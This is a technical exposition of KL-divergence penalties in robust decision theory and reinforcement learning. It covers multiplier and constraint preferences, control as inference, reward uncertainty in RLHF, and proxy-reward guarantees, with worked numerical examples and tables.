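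The two rules also differ on small bets. Consider a bet with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 per unit of stake. With a radius of 0.18, the deduction is 0.6 per unit of stake, so the decision-maker refuses the bet at every stake, however small. With a price of 1.67, the decision-maker accepts any stake below 1.67, because the deduction grows with the square of the stake. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture with code, plots the same effect as a kink in the indifference curves of constraint preferences, where a two-state plan pays the same in both states. If the states are equally likely under P and the radius is 0.12, the better state has a worst-case probability of about 0.26, however small its advantage. Away from the kink, the lecture adjusts ρ and λ to make the two kinds of indifference curve tangent. With logarithmic utility and a plan that pays 3 in one state and 1 in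 the other, a price of 2 corresponds to a radius of 0.036.

A fixed radius creates a further difficulty when choices unfold over time, because the adversary has one budget for the whole horizon. Suppose that after the first period the decision-maker reconsiders every distribution in the original ball. The adversary can pick one that gave almost no probability to what happened. Divergence in an improbable branch uses almost none of the budget, so the adversary can tilt everything that follows almost without limit. Chen and Epstein avoid this with a separate budget for each period. Hansen and Sargent carry the remaining budget forward and forbid the adversary to revise the probabilities of past events, which they admit requires a form of commitment. Multiplier preferences avoid the problem because they have no budget to track.

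### The same choices as exponential utility

The entropic value −λ log E_P[exp(−r/λ)] rises exactly when E_P[−exp(−r/λ)] rises, so ranking options by entropic value is the same as ranking them by expected utility under P, with the utility function −exp(−r/λ). A person with this utility function has constant absolute risk aversion, equal to 1/λ, meaning that their willingness to take a gamble doesn't depend on their existing wealth. A person can have this utility function while trusting P completely.

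At λ = 1, the project from the earlier sections has an entropic value of 0.841. One person might arrive at that figure by worrying that the success rate is really 0.768 and adding the adversary's penalty of 0.073. Another might accept the rate of 0.9 but dislike risk. Both would prefer a sure 0.85 to the project, and the project to a sure 0.83. As long as all the bets share one nominal distribution, no one can distinguish these two people by their choices. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, notes that Jacobson and Whittle had already observed versions of this equivalence.

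The two interpretations still imply different responses to new evidence. Suppose a long series of tests confirms the rate of 0.9. A person who set λ out of doubt about P should raise it, while a person who dislikes risk has no reason to. So an argument that λ protects against a wrong model needs support beyond the choices themselves, such as evidence about how wrong the model might be.

Constraint preferences are easier to distinguish from risk aversion. Someone with a smooth utility function who trusts P will accept any favorable bet at a small enough stake, but someone with a fixed radius will refuse some favorable bets at every stake.

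### How Strzalecki's axioms separate doubt from dislike of risk

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) describe a general class of preferences that contains both rules. A person with these variational preferences scores an option by

min over Q of { E_Q[u] + c(Q) },

where u is utility and c is a convex cost function whose lowest value is zero. Setting c(Q) = λ·KL(Q||P) gives multiplier preferences. A cost of zero inside a convex set and infinity outside it gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, and constraint preferences are the case where the set is a KL ball. If every distribution except P has infinite cost, the result is ordinary expected utility.

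The class is wider than Gilboa and Schmeidler's because its independence axiom is weaker. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom, mixing two options with a constant one never changes their ranking. Such mixing shrinks the stakes and shifts the general level of utility. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini require only that the ranking not depend on which constant is used at given proportions, so the stakes can affect the ranking but the level cannot. The reversal between A and B when their rewards doubled violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom but is consistent with the weaker one.

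Strzalecki shows that multiplier preferences are exactly the variational preferences that obey Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options pay the same unless some event happens, changing that common payment must not change their ranking. The result holds given a technical continuity condition and at least three disjoint events that matter to the decision-maker.

The proof also shows where the exponential comes from. Under the sure-thing principle, the score takes the form E_P[φ(u)] for some increasing function φ. The variational axioms imply that adding a constant k to every utility does not change the ranking, so φ(x + k) = α(k)φ(x) + β(k) for some numbers α(k) > 0 and β(k). Up to scale and an added constant, the only increasing, concave solutions are φ(x) = −exp(−x/λ) and φ(x) = x. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the exponential corresponds to a KL penalty.

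None of the axioms mentions KL divergence, yet any other statistical distance used as the penalty would break the sure-thing principle. The axioms are therefore a better argument for KL than tractability is. But they support only a fixed price, and the argument persuades only someone who accepts the sure-thing principle, which many people's choices violate. In another of Ellsberg's experiments, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only by adding the same prize for yellow to both bets. Multiplier preferences with one nominal distribution for the whole urn can't produce this pattern.

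Multiplier preferences can produce the choices in the two-urn experiment, which Strzalecki uses to separate doubt from dislike of risk. The options involve two sources of uncertainty, lotteries with known odds and states of the world with unknown odds. A person with multiplier preferences applies the utility u to the lotteries and the more cautious −exp(−u/λ) to the states. If the prize is 1, utility equals the prize, and λ = 1, this person values a bet on the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls at 0.5 and a bet on the urn with unknown proportions at 0.38. A person with exponential utility and no doubts about the nominal distribution would value both bets at 0.38.

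The amount of sure money that a person would accept in place of the bet on the known urn therefore gives the curvature of u, and the amount for the unknown urn then gives λ. Strzalecki also proves a version without objective odds, in which the person has different attitudes to two subjective sources of uncertainty.

### What the ball surrounds

So far, P has been a distribution over outcomes. A statistician usually builds P from a model, which gives the probability of each outcome for each value of the parameters, and a posterior distribution, which describes beliefs about the parameters after seeing data. An adversary could tilt the model, the posterior, or the predictive distribution obtained by combining them.

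Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, put the KL ball around the posterior. They score each action by its highest expected loss over the ball, where the loss depends on the action and the unknown parameters. They do this partly because it is hard to specify a set of plausible errors for every component of a high-dimensional model, and the decision-maker needs protection only for the quantities that enter the loss.

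The journal version appeared in 2016 and drew published replies. Robert and Rousseau, in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, object that a large data set makes the posterior very concentrated, so a ball of fixed radius around it gives a "(probably) fake impression of robustness". Suppose Option A's mean of 1 is an estimate from 10,000 observations, under a model with standard deviation 1. The posterior for the mean then has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a ball of radius 0.18 around it lowers the expected reward by only 0.006. The same ball around the predictive distribution of the next reward lowers it by 0.6. If the model is wrong, more data will narrow the posterior without correcting the error. A fixed-radius ball around the posterior can still test how sensitive a decision is to beliefs about the parameters, but it protects poorly against a misspecified model.

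Robert and Rousseau also find it puzzling that each action has its own worst-case distribution, because a Bayesian's beliefs should not depend on the action. This objection applies to every tilt by reward, wherever the ball is centered. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, answer that the worst-case probabilities are a device for finding robust decisions and need not be anyone's beliefs. They add that, under suitable conditions, the adversary can move first without changing the solution. In that case, the robust decision is also the best ordinary Bayesian decision under a single distribution.

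Their own proposal charges the adversary separately for the two parts. Let λ₁ be the price per nat for tilting beliefs about the parameters, and λ₂ the price for tilting the model at given parameters. If the reward is normal with variance σ² around an unknown mean, and beliefs about that mean are normal with mean m and variance τ², the value of the option is

m − τ²/(2λ₁) − σ²/(2λ₂).

The first deduction shrinks as data accumulate, because data reduce τ². The second remains because it reflects doubt about the model. When λ₁ = λ₂, the two deductions combine into a single tilt of the predictive distribution, whose variance is σ² + τ². Gary Chamberlain recommends working directly with the predictive distribution. Hansen and Sargent consider λ₁ = λ₂ too restrictive for many problems, and cite Hansen and Miao (2018) on continuous environments in which λ₁ and λ₂ have to differ.

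If the decision-maker doubts both parts at once, the problem falls outside the framework that Strzalecki used. Hansen and Sargent rely on an extension by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2025), which gives the decision-maker two rankings. The first is incomplete because it places one option above another only if that option ranks higher under every model considered, after allowing for each model's misspecification. The second is complete, governs actual choices, and adds caution about which model to use.

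### Setting the radius or the price

Hu and Hong connect the radius to a chance constraint, which requires an outcome to be acceptable with at least a given probability. In terms of rewards, suppose the decision-maker wants r to fall below some level c with probability at most ε under P. For any λ > 0, that probability is at most E_P[exp(−(r − c)/λ)], because the exponential exceeds 1 whenever r is below c. It is therefore enough that this expectation be at most ε for some λ. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

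V(λ) − λ log(1/ε) ≥ c,

and the left side is the dual objective at radius ρ = log(1/ε). So if the worst expected reward over that ball is above c, the reward falls below c with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.05 the radius is about 3.0, and for ε = 0.01 it is about 4.6.

The fixed radius matches Nemirovski and Shapiro's conservative approximation of the chance constraint, which can be much stricter than the constraint itself. For a normal reward, a radius of 3.0 puts the worst-case mean 2.45 standard deviations below the nominal one. The reward falls below that level with probability 0.7 percent, well under the permitted 5 percent. A radius of about 1.35 would match the 5 percent level.

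This correspondence also measures how much risk the decision-maker tolerates if P is right, rather than doubt about P, because ε is computed under P. A model error of 3 nats is enormous, since one observation would typically favor the worst-case distribution over P by about 20 to 1. The radius of 0.18 used for A and B corresponds to ε = 0.84, which no one would choose as a chance constraint.

A different result applies when a chance constraint must hold for every distribution in a ball. Hu and Hong prove that this robust constraint is equivalent to the original one under P with a smaller permitted probability of violation. If the permitted probability is 5 percent, a radius of 0.01 reduces it to 2.5 percent, a radius of 0.1 to 0.27 percent, and a radius of 1 to about 4 in 100 billion, so a radius of 3 would be far too large to be practical.

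Statistical detectability measures doubt about P more directly. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent proposed a method, which Strzalecki describes as heuristic, based on detection error probabilities. Suppose n observations come from either P or the worst-case distribution, with equal prior probability, and an analyst guesses which by comparing likelihoods. The detection error probability is the chance that the guess is wrong. If this probability is high, the data could easily have come from the worst case, so guarding against that case is reasonable, but if it is close to zero, the worst case is too far from P to take seriously.

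For a normal reward with known variance, the error probability is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √(nρ/2). With 30 observations and a radius of 0.18, this is 5 percent. Requiring an error probability of at least 10 percent limits the radius to about 0.11, where A beats B. So the choice between A and B depends on whether the analyst picks 5 or 10 percent, and there is no reason within the method to prefer either percentage. More observations lower the permitted radius.

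Detectability is a reason to prefer a fixed radius to a fixed price. At a radius of 0.18, the worst cases of A and B are equally hard to detect. At a price of 1.67, 30 observations give an error probability of 5 percent for A's worst case and 37 percent for B's, so the decision-maker does not guard B against much larger errors that the data also cannot rule out. Economists nevertheless use multiplier preferences in most applications because, as Strzalecki notes, they are easier to analyze.

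Strzalecki's method of comparing bets on two urns is the remaining way to set λ. It measures how cautious a person is, which helps predict that person's behavior. It gives less guidance on how cautious to be elsewhere, since doubt about the contents of an urn may have little to do with doubt about an economic model. Hansen and Sargent similarly say it is not clear that a radius set in one environment carries over to another, and that settling what does carry over would take "more structure or information from other sources".

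## Two opposite tilts: the adversary's and the agent's

KL-penalized choice uses the same formula as the adversary's problem, with the opposite sign. The adversary's value is the entropic value,

−λ log E_P[exp(−r/λ)] = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + λ·KL(Q||P) }.

Putting f = r/β into the Donsker–Varadhan formula, with π0 in place of P, gives the agent's value,

β log E_π0[exp(r/β)] = max over π of { E_π[r] − β·KL(π||π0) }.

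The KL penalty is zero if the adversary leaves P unchanged or the agent keeps to π0. The adversary's optimal value is therefore at most the mean reward under P, while the agent's is at least the mean reward under π0.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, treat both values as cases of one function, (1/s) log E[exp(s·r)]. It equals the agent's value at s = 1/β and the adversary's at s = −1/λ. As s rises from −∞ to ∞, the function rises from the lowest possible reward, through the mean at s = 0, to the highest. Ortega and Braun give each node of a decision tree its own s. It is large and positive for the agent's moves, zero for chance events such as dice rolls, and large and negative for an opponent's moves.

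### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 0 or 3 with equal probability. The reference policy π0 picks each action half the time.

An adversary with λ = 1 lowers the probability that the risky action gives a reward of 3 from 0.5 to 0.047. The risky action's expected reward falls to 0.14, and adding the adversary's penalty of 0.50 gives a robust value of 0.64. The safe action always gives a reward of 1, so tilting cannot change its value, and a robust decision-maker chooses it.

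A KL-penalized agent with β = 1 uses the expected rewards, 1 and 1.5. It multiplies the odds of the risky action by exp(0.5), or 1.65, and takes that action with probability 0.62. The agent's value is 1.28, slightly above the reference policy's mean reward of 1.25. If the agent also tilts the outcomes toward high reward, with the same KL penalty coefficient of 1, the risky action's value rises to 2.36 and its probability to 0.80.

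| Rule | Value of safe | Value of risky | Probability of risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best robust value, λ = 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| KL-penalized choice on robust values, λ = β = 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| KL-penalized choice on expected rewards, β = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| KL-penalized choice with outcomes tilted upward, β = 1 | 1 | 2.36 | 0.80 |

The second and third rows have the same KL penalty on the policy, but only the agent in the second row moves toward the safe action, because of the adversary.

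### From a shared dual to a robust agent

DRO over a KL ball protects against every environment in the ball. KL-penalized choice has the same dual, but that does not by itself make it robust to a KL ball of environments.

The two duals are the same only up to a sign, and the guarantee depends on the sign. The adversary's value gives a floor on the expected reward under any Q, namely V(λ) − λ·KL(Q||P). With the sign reversed, the same inequality gives a ceiling,

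E_Q[r] ≤ β log E_P[exp(r/β)] + β·KL(Q||P).

For the earlier project with a nominal success rate of 0.9, the value at β = 1 is 0.935. The true success rate is therefore at most 0.935 plus the KL divergence of the true distribution from P. This doesn't reassure someone who worries that the project will fail, because it doesn't limit how low the success rate could be.

The argument also works only if both problems tilt the same object. A KL ball around π0 contains policies, and outcomes enter the agent's problem only through each action's expected reward. If the risky action gave a certain reward of 1.5 instead of 0 or 3, the agent would still take it with probability 0.62, although the action's robust value would rise from 0.64 to 1.5. The agent's rule treats the gamble and the certain reward alike, so it cannot be protecting the agent against errors in the gamble's odds.

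Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same conclusion for decisions made over many steps. They show that a penalty on the policy accounts for uncertainty about the reward but not about the dynamics, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. Protection against wrong dynamics requires a further penalty that depends on the value function, the expected future reward from each state. The value function matters because an error in the odds of reaching two states does little harm if the states are equally good. A penalty computed from π and π0 alone doesn't include those values.

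The penalty may still help by accident. Suppose the risky action's true chance of paying 3 is 0.25, which is 0.13 nats from even odds. The unpenalized agent always takes the risky action and averages 0.75, while the penalized agent averages 0.84 and the reference policy 0.875. The penalty helps because π0 takes the safe action more often than the unpenalized agent does. If the safe action instead pays 2, the unpenalized agent always takes it, which is best both under P and in the worst case. The penalized agent takes the risky action 38 percent of the time because π0 takes it half the time.

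The penalty does keep the agent's performance close to that of the reference policy. If every reward lies between 0 and M, Pinsker's inequality implies that the expected rewards of π and π0 differ by at most M·√(KL(π||π0)/2). This bound holds in any environment, whether or not it is near P, provided that the policies stay the same. The penalized agent is therefore roughly as robust or fragile as π0, and will probably perform badly in environments where π0 does.

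The remaining difference is that the agent draws its actions from the tilted policy, while nobody samples outcomes from the adversary's worst-case distribution. Ortega and Braun suggest that the coefficient on a variable can reflect how much control the agent has over it. On that view, it makes sense to maximize over the agent's own actions and, as a precaution, minimize over everything else.

### A theorem with nearly the same conclusion

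*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) gives the best published case for a link between policy penalties and robustness to changes in the dynamics. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning gives an agent a bonus for keeping its policy random, and up to a constant this bonus is a KL penalty toward a uniform π0.

In their opening example, a simulated robot learns to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put a barrier in the way. The policy from ordinary reinforcement learning always takes one route and almost always hits the barrier. The maximum entropy policy has learned many routes, some of which still reach the goal.

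Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound on the worst-case reward over a set of altered dynamics, but the agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward. At each step this is the logarithm of the original reward, divided by the number of steps, plus the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes low rewards count heavily, which is a common way to produce risk aversion. The entropy term favors states where the dynamics are already random, which should be harder for an adversary to exploit. The set of altered dynamics is defined by a divergence other than KL, one that is large when the adversary makes a common transition rare, and the set grows with the randomness of the policy. They find robustness only at fairly large entropy coefficients, and they stress that it doesn't extend to the reward on which the agent trained.

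The theorem shows that randomness can be a useful hedge when an agent also has a suitably pessimistic reward. It gives less support to a KL penalty toward an arbitrary reference policy π0. If π0 always took one route in the puck example, the penalty would discourage the varied routes that got the puck around the barrier.

### Control as inference and its optimism

An agent that tilts outcomes as well as actions may look like a contrivance, but a well-known way of deriving KL-penalized choice produces one. Control as inference recasts the choice of a policy as a problem of Bayesian updating. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds to each step a yes-or-no variable for whether the step is "optimal". The probability of a yes is exp(r), with rewards shifted so that none is positive. Conditioning on a yes at every step gives each trajectory, meaning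 a full sequence of states and actions, a probability proportional to

(its ordinary probability) × exp(total reward).

The agent's policy is the probability of each action given that every step is optimal. Conditioning on optimality exponentially tilts the joint distribution of actions and outcomes.

In the example, subtracting 3 from every reward makes the highest reward zero. The safe action is then optimal with probability exp(−2), or 0.135, and the risky one with probability 0.5·exp(−3) + 0.5, or 0.525. If both actions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the risky action a probability of 0.525/(0.525 + 0.135), the 0.80 in the last row of the table. Conditioning on optimality also raises the chance that the risky action pays 3, from 0.5 to 0.95.

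If the dynamics are deterministic, only the actions can shift, and exact inference gives KL-penalized choice. If they are random, the value of action a in state s becomes

r(s, a) + β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)],

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is its value. Ordinary planning would use the mean, r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]. Levine points out that one very good next state can dominate the exponential average, even if other likely states are terrible. For example, take an action that pays 3 with probability 0.1 and −10 with probability 0.9, so that its mean is −8.7. At β = 1 exact inference values it at 0.70. With a uniform π0 and a sure reward of 1 as the alternative, the agent takes this action 42 percent of the time. KL-penalized choice on expected rewards takes it about 6 times in 100,000.

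Levine traces the problem to an assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. An agent with that power would steer away from the bad outcomes of risky actions, but real agents rarely have it. Levine instead fixes the dynamics at their true values and lets only the policy vary. The exponential average over next states then becomes an ordinary mean, and the result is KL-penalized choice on expected rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and correction. The correction removes the optimism and leaves the agent neutral about the spread of outcomes. Making the agent cautious would require the opposite tilt, toward bad outcomes.

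In *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, Ito and Kashima (2024) connect the cautious, neutral and optimistic versions through one parameter, η. They fit the policy to the tilted trajectories using Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. The policy is risk-averse when η is positive and risk-seeking when η is negative. It approaches the corrected, neutral policy as η approaches 0, and the exact-inference policy as η approaches −1. In the example, the probability of the risky action is 0.41 at η = 1, 0.62 at η = 0 and 0.80 at η = −1.

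Ito and Kashima also prove that under deterministic dynamics every value of η gives the same policy. They suggest that this offers some insight into the robustness of maximum entropy control. The reason is that at the optimum the penalized reward is the same for every action:

r(a) − β log(π*(a)/π0(a)) = β log E_π0[exp(r/β)].

In the example, with expected rewards, both sides are 1.28 for either action, so an adversary who could only change how often the agent picks each action would gain nothing. This form of robustness protects the penalized reward against errors in the agent's own sampling, but it offers little assurance if the model of the environment is wrong.

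### Separate prices for the policy and the environment

Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, fit all of these cases into one problem by giving the policy and the transitions separate KL penalties. (They minimize costs, and their weights are the reciprocals of the prices used here.) The robust version for rewards is

max over π, min over Q of E[ r − β log(π/π0) + λ log(Q/P) ],

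summed over the steps, where Q is an artificial distribution for the next state and P the true one. The optimistic version maximizes over Q and subtracts the last term. Different settings recover familiar problems:

| Penalty on the policy | Transitions | Resulting problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed at P | Ordinary control |
| β | Fixed at P | KL-penalized choice |
| None | Tilted toward low reward at price λ | Risk-averse control |
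| β | Tilted toward low reward at price λ | Risk-averse control with a KL-penalized policy |
| β | Tilted toward high reward at price β | Exact control as inference |

Bhole and colleagues describe risk-sensitive control as a soft form of distributionally robust control, with the multiplier fixed in advance instead of solved for from a radius. This distinction, drawn earlier, applies to the multiplier on transitions and does not determine β.

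*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed a planner with two coefficients, in which the second tilt applies to beliefs about the transition probabilities. The penalty on the policy represents limited resources for deliberation, and the penalty on beliefs represents distrust of the model. An agent can have ample time to deliberate and a poor model, or the reverse, so there is no general reason for the coefficients to match.

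For a single decision, applying the adversary's tilt and then the agent's gives the value

β log E_π0[ (E_P[exp(−r/λ)])^(−λ/β) ].

The optimistic case replaces λ with −β, which makes the outer exponent 1 and merges the two averages into one. Bhole and colleagues show that this makes computation much easier. After an exponential change of variable, the equation for the value function becomes linear, and one can estimate the value by sampling trajectories from the reference behavior and averaging the exponential of their total reward. Solutions to simple tasks also combine into solutions to harder ones. When the dynamics are random, however, this approach is optimistic about outcomes, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who wanted the KL terms for safety.

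The same target can produce either attitude toward risk, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. Let T be the distribution over trajectories after tilting both actions and outcomes, and let T_π be the distribution that policy π produces under the true dynamics. Minimizing KL(T_π||T) gives KL-penalized choice, with probability 0.62 on the risky action, while minimizing KL(T||T_π) gives exact inference, with probability 0.80. Neither direction gives the cautious answer, because T gives extra weight to high-reward trajectories.

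Bhole and colleagues also consider an agent that repeats the choice, each time using its latest policy as the new reference. They prove that no round makes the policy worse, as measured by the objective without the policy penalty. In the example with β = 1 and expected rewards, the probability of the risky action rises from 0.62 after one round to 0.99 after ten. With the adversary present at λ = 1, it falls from 0.41 to 0.03. λ affects which action the policy approaches, while β affects how fast it moves, so a KL penalty toward a moving reference does not keep the agent cautious in the long run.

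All of this requires random dynamics. If an action leads to one next state with certainty, any distribution that gives another next state positive probability has infinite KL divergence from the true one, so a ball of finite radius contains only the true dynamics.

### When the reward is uncertain

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that a language model writing a response is in this deterministic position. Each new piece of text simply joins the text before it, so the uncertain quantity is the reward. (A model that searches the web or converses with a user would face random transitions again.) They replace the reward model's single score for a response with a distribution p over scores, then derive an effective reward to use in the ordinary KL-penalized objective. The result is

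±β log E_p[exp(±r/β)],

with the same sign in both places.

The plus sign comes from control as inference. The probability that a response is optimal is exp(r/β), averaged over the possible rewards. By Jensen's inequality, the effective reward is above the mean, so uncertainty about a response makes it more attractive. The minus sign comes from an adversary who picks the distribution of the reward, subject to a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence from p. This gives the entropic value of the reward, and uncertainty makes the response less attractive.

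Hahami and colleagues call the inflated value the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model, given their assumption about optimality and no concern for robustness. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about optimality. A Bayesian agent maximizing expected reward minus β times KL(π||π0) would use the mean of the possible rewards. The inflation arises because conditioning on an optimal response also raises the estimated reward, just as it raised the chance that the risky action would yield 3.

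The earlier expansion of the entropic value covers both branches, with a plus sign on the variance for the inflated one:

μ ± σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) ± …

Here μ, σ² and κ₃ are the mean, variance and third central moment of the reward under p.

The robust branch includes three rules that other researchers had proposed for combining the scores an ensemble of reward models gives to the same response. The first two are limits of the entropic value, which approaches the ensemble's mean as β grows and its lowest score as β approaches zero. Stopping the expansion at the variance term gives the third rule, the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

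Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the variance 0.16.

| β | Inflated value | Robust value | Mean minus σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.705 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.945 | 0.385 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.989 | 0.080 | −0.80 |

At β = 0.05 the variance rule gives −0.80, although no model scored the response below 0. Hahami and colleagues make the same point with a similar ensemble, noting that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value. They still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores give poor estimates of the higher moments. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent for five models.

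The formula has one coefficient because Hahami and colleagues, for simplicity, use the same KL penalty coefficient β for the adversary and the policy. They say that the two "play distinct roles and need not coincide", and that the adversary's could be a multiple of β. With normal rewards and a shared coefficient, the policy is proportional to π0·exp(μ/β − σ²/(2β²)). Halving β to let the policy move further from π0 therefore doubles the weight on the mean but quadruples the weight on the variance, which a developer who trusts the reward model no less than before has no reason to want. If the adversary has a separate coefficient λ, the variance term is σ²/(2λβ), and halving β with λ held fixed doubles both weights.

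A standard reward model produces a single score rather than a distribution, so both branches return that score unchanged. The KL penalty on the policy still applies, but it adds no pessimism about the score. The KL penalty is easier to justify as a form of robustness when the adversary can lower the rewards themselves, subject to a suitable penalty for doing so. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* illustrates the separation in a training algorithm. The user sets the adversary's radius, and at each update the algorithm solves for the adversary's multiplier and passes the reweighted loss to the policy update.

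## The KL penalty as protection against a wrong reward

A worst-case argument produces the agent's KL penalty if the adversary can change only the rewards. The earlier sections used the Donsker–Varadhan formula to write a log-moment-generating function as a maximum over distributions. This derivation uses the formula in the other direction, to write the KL divergence as a maximum over functions.

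Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the reward r(a) overstates the true reward of action a, so that the true reward is r − Δ. Setting f = Δ/β in the formula, with π0 as the nominal distribution, gives for every policy π

E_π[Δ] ≤ β·KL(π||π0) + β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)].

If E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] is at most 1, the last term is zero or negative, so E_π[Δ] cannot exceed β·KL(π||π0). The error Δ(a) = β log(π(a)/π0(a)) reaches this limit. Its average under π is β·KL(π||π0) by definition, and the average of π/π0 under π0 is 1, so the error satisfies the condition. Therefore

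β·KL(π||π0) = max { E_π[Δ] : E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1 },

and subtracting both sides from E_π[r] gives

E_π[r] − β·KL(π||π0) = min { E_π[r − Δ] : E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1 }.

Choosing a policy with a KL penalty thus maximizes the worst-case expected reward over a set of altered rewards. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this set and calls it the robust set. The set depends on π0 and β but not on the policy the agent chooses.

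The condition on Δ mainly limits how often the reward can be far too high. By Markov's inequality, the probability that π0 picks an action overrated by x or more is at most exp(−x/β). At β = 1, no more than 5 percent of the reference policy's actions can be overrated by 3 or more. A single action can be overrated by at most β log(1/π0(a)). With the same β, this limit is 0.69 for an action that π0 takes half the time and 6.9 for one it takes once in a thousand times. By Jensen's inequality, the average error under π0 cannot be positive, so an adversary who lowers the reward of some actions must raise the reward of others.

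### Why the worst case makes all actions equal

Suppose π0 takes each of two actions half the time, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β = 1. The KL-penalized policy takes them with probabilities 0.27 and 0.73. The worst errors are log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 and log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38. The adversary subtracts these errors from the rewards, which raises the first from 0 to 0.62 and lowers the second from 1 to 0.62.

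Other policies have a lower worst case:

| Probabilities of the two actions | Worst altered rewards | Worst expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.27, 0.73 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 1.61, 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 0, 1 | unlimited, 0.31 | 0.31 |

If the agent always takes the second action, the adversary can lower that action's reward as far as its constraint allows and compensate by raising the first action's reward, which the agent never receives. If the agent sometimes takes the first action, it receives the raised reward some of the time, which offsets part of its loss.

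At the optimal policy, the altered reward is the penalized reward from the previous section, which equals β log E_π0[exp(r/β)] for every action. In the worst case for a KL-penalized agent, therefore, all actions are equally good and every difference in r is an error. Ortega and Lee (2014) prove this for a single decision in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* and connect it to a property of Nash equilibria, in which each player is indifferent among the options they use, given the other's strategy.

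The value is the same if the adversary moves first. The agent would then take the action with the highest altered reward, so the adversary makes that maximum as low as possible. Leaving any action below the maximum would waste part of the allowance, so the adversary sets every altered reward to the same level c. The lowest c that satisfies E_π0[exp((r − c)/β)] ≤ 1 is again β log E_π0[exp(r/β)], or 0.62 here.

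### A guarantee for a proxy reward

A developer usually can't tell whether a reward model's errors lie in the robust set. The first inequality still applies if they don't. Write U for the proxy reward that the agent optimizes and V for the true reward. With Δ = U − V,

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − β·KL(π||π0) − β log E_π0[exp((U − V)/β)].

The last term measures the proxy's error on actions drawn from π0 and is the same for every π. So the policy with the highest guaranteed true reward is the one that maximizes E_π[U] − β·KL(π||π0), which is KL-penalized choice. The developer doesn't need to know the error term to find this policy, only to know how high the guarantee is. This is the best argument for reading the penalty as a form of robustness. (If U is an average over a finite sample and V the corresponding true average, U − V is sampling error, and the same inequality leads to PAC-Bayes bounds.)

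The guarantee covers the distribution shift that occurs when the agent moves from π0 toward actions that score well, while the environment, the proxy and the true reward stay fixed. A proxy can be accurate on the responses a language model gave before training and inaccurate on those it gives afterward. The KL term limits how much damage this shift can do. It does not protect against changes in the questions users ask or in the facts that make a response good or bad.

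In the two-action example, suppose the true rewards are 0 and −1, so the proxy has the wrong sign for the second action. The error is 0 for the first action and 2 for the second, and the error term is log(0.5 + 0.5·exp(2)) = 1.43. The policy's true expected reward is −0.73, which is above the guaranteed 0.62 − 1.43 = −0.81. The reference policy would have earned −0.5 and an unpenalized agent −1, so the penalty reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

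This example also shows that the policy with the highest guarantee doesn't always have the highest true reward. At β = 1, the guarantee for π0 is 0.5 − 1.43 = −0.93, which is lower than the highest guarantee, −0.81, but π0 has a higher true reward than the policy with that guarantee.

### How close the guarantee is to the truth

The true reward exceeds the guarantee by β times the KL divergence of π from π0 tilted by (U − V)/β, by the exact form of the Donsker–Varadhan identity. The guarantee is therefore exact only when π equals that tilted distribution, which means the agent selects actions only for their errors, U − V. An agent that selects actions for their proxy score usually gets more true reward than the guarantee, sometimes much more.

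For example, suppose π0 takes a neutral action with probability 0.5, a good one with probability 0.499 and a disastrous one with probability 0.001. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −10, but the proxy assigns the disastrous action a reward of 2. The proxy is correct for 99.9 percent of the actions π0 takes, but an agent that maximizes it without a KL penalty would always choose the disastrous action.

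| β | Chance of the disastrous action | True expected reward | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.7% | −0.08 | −9.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.74 | −7.82 |
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.69 | −4.48 |
| 4 | 0.14% | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 14 | 0.11% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| π0 | 0.10% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

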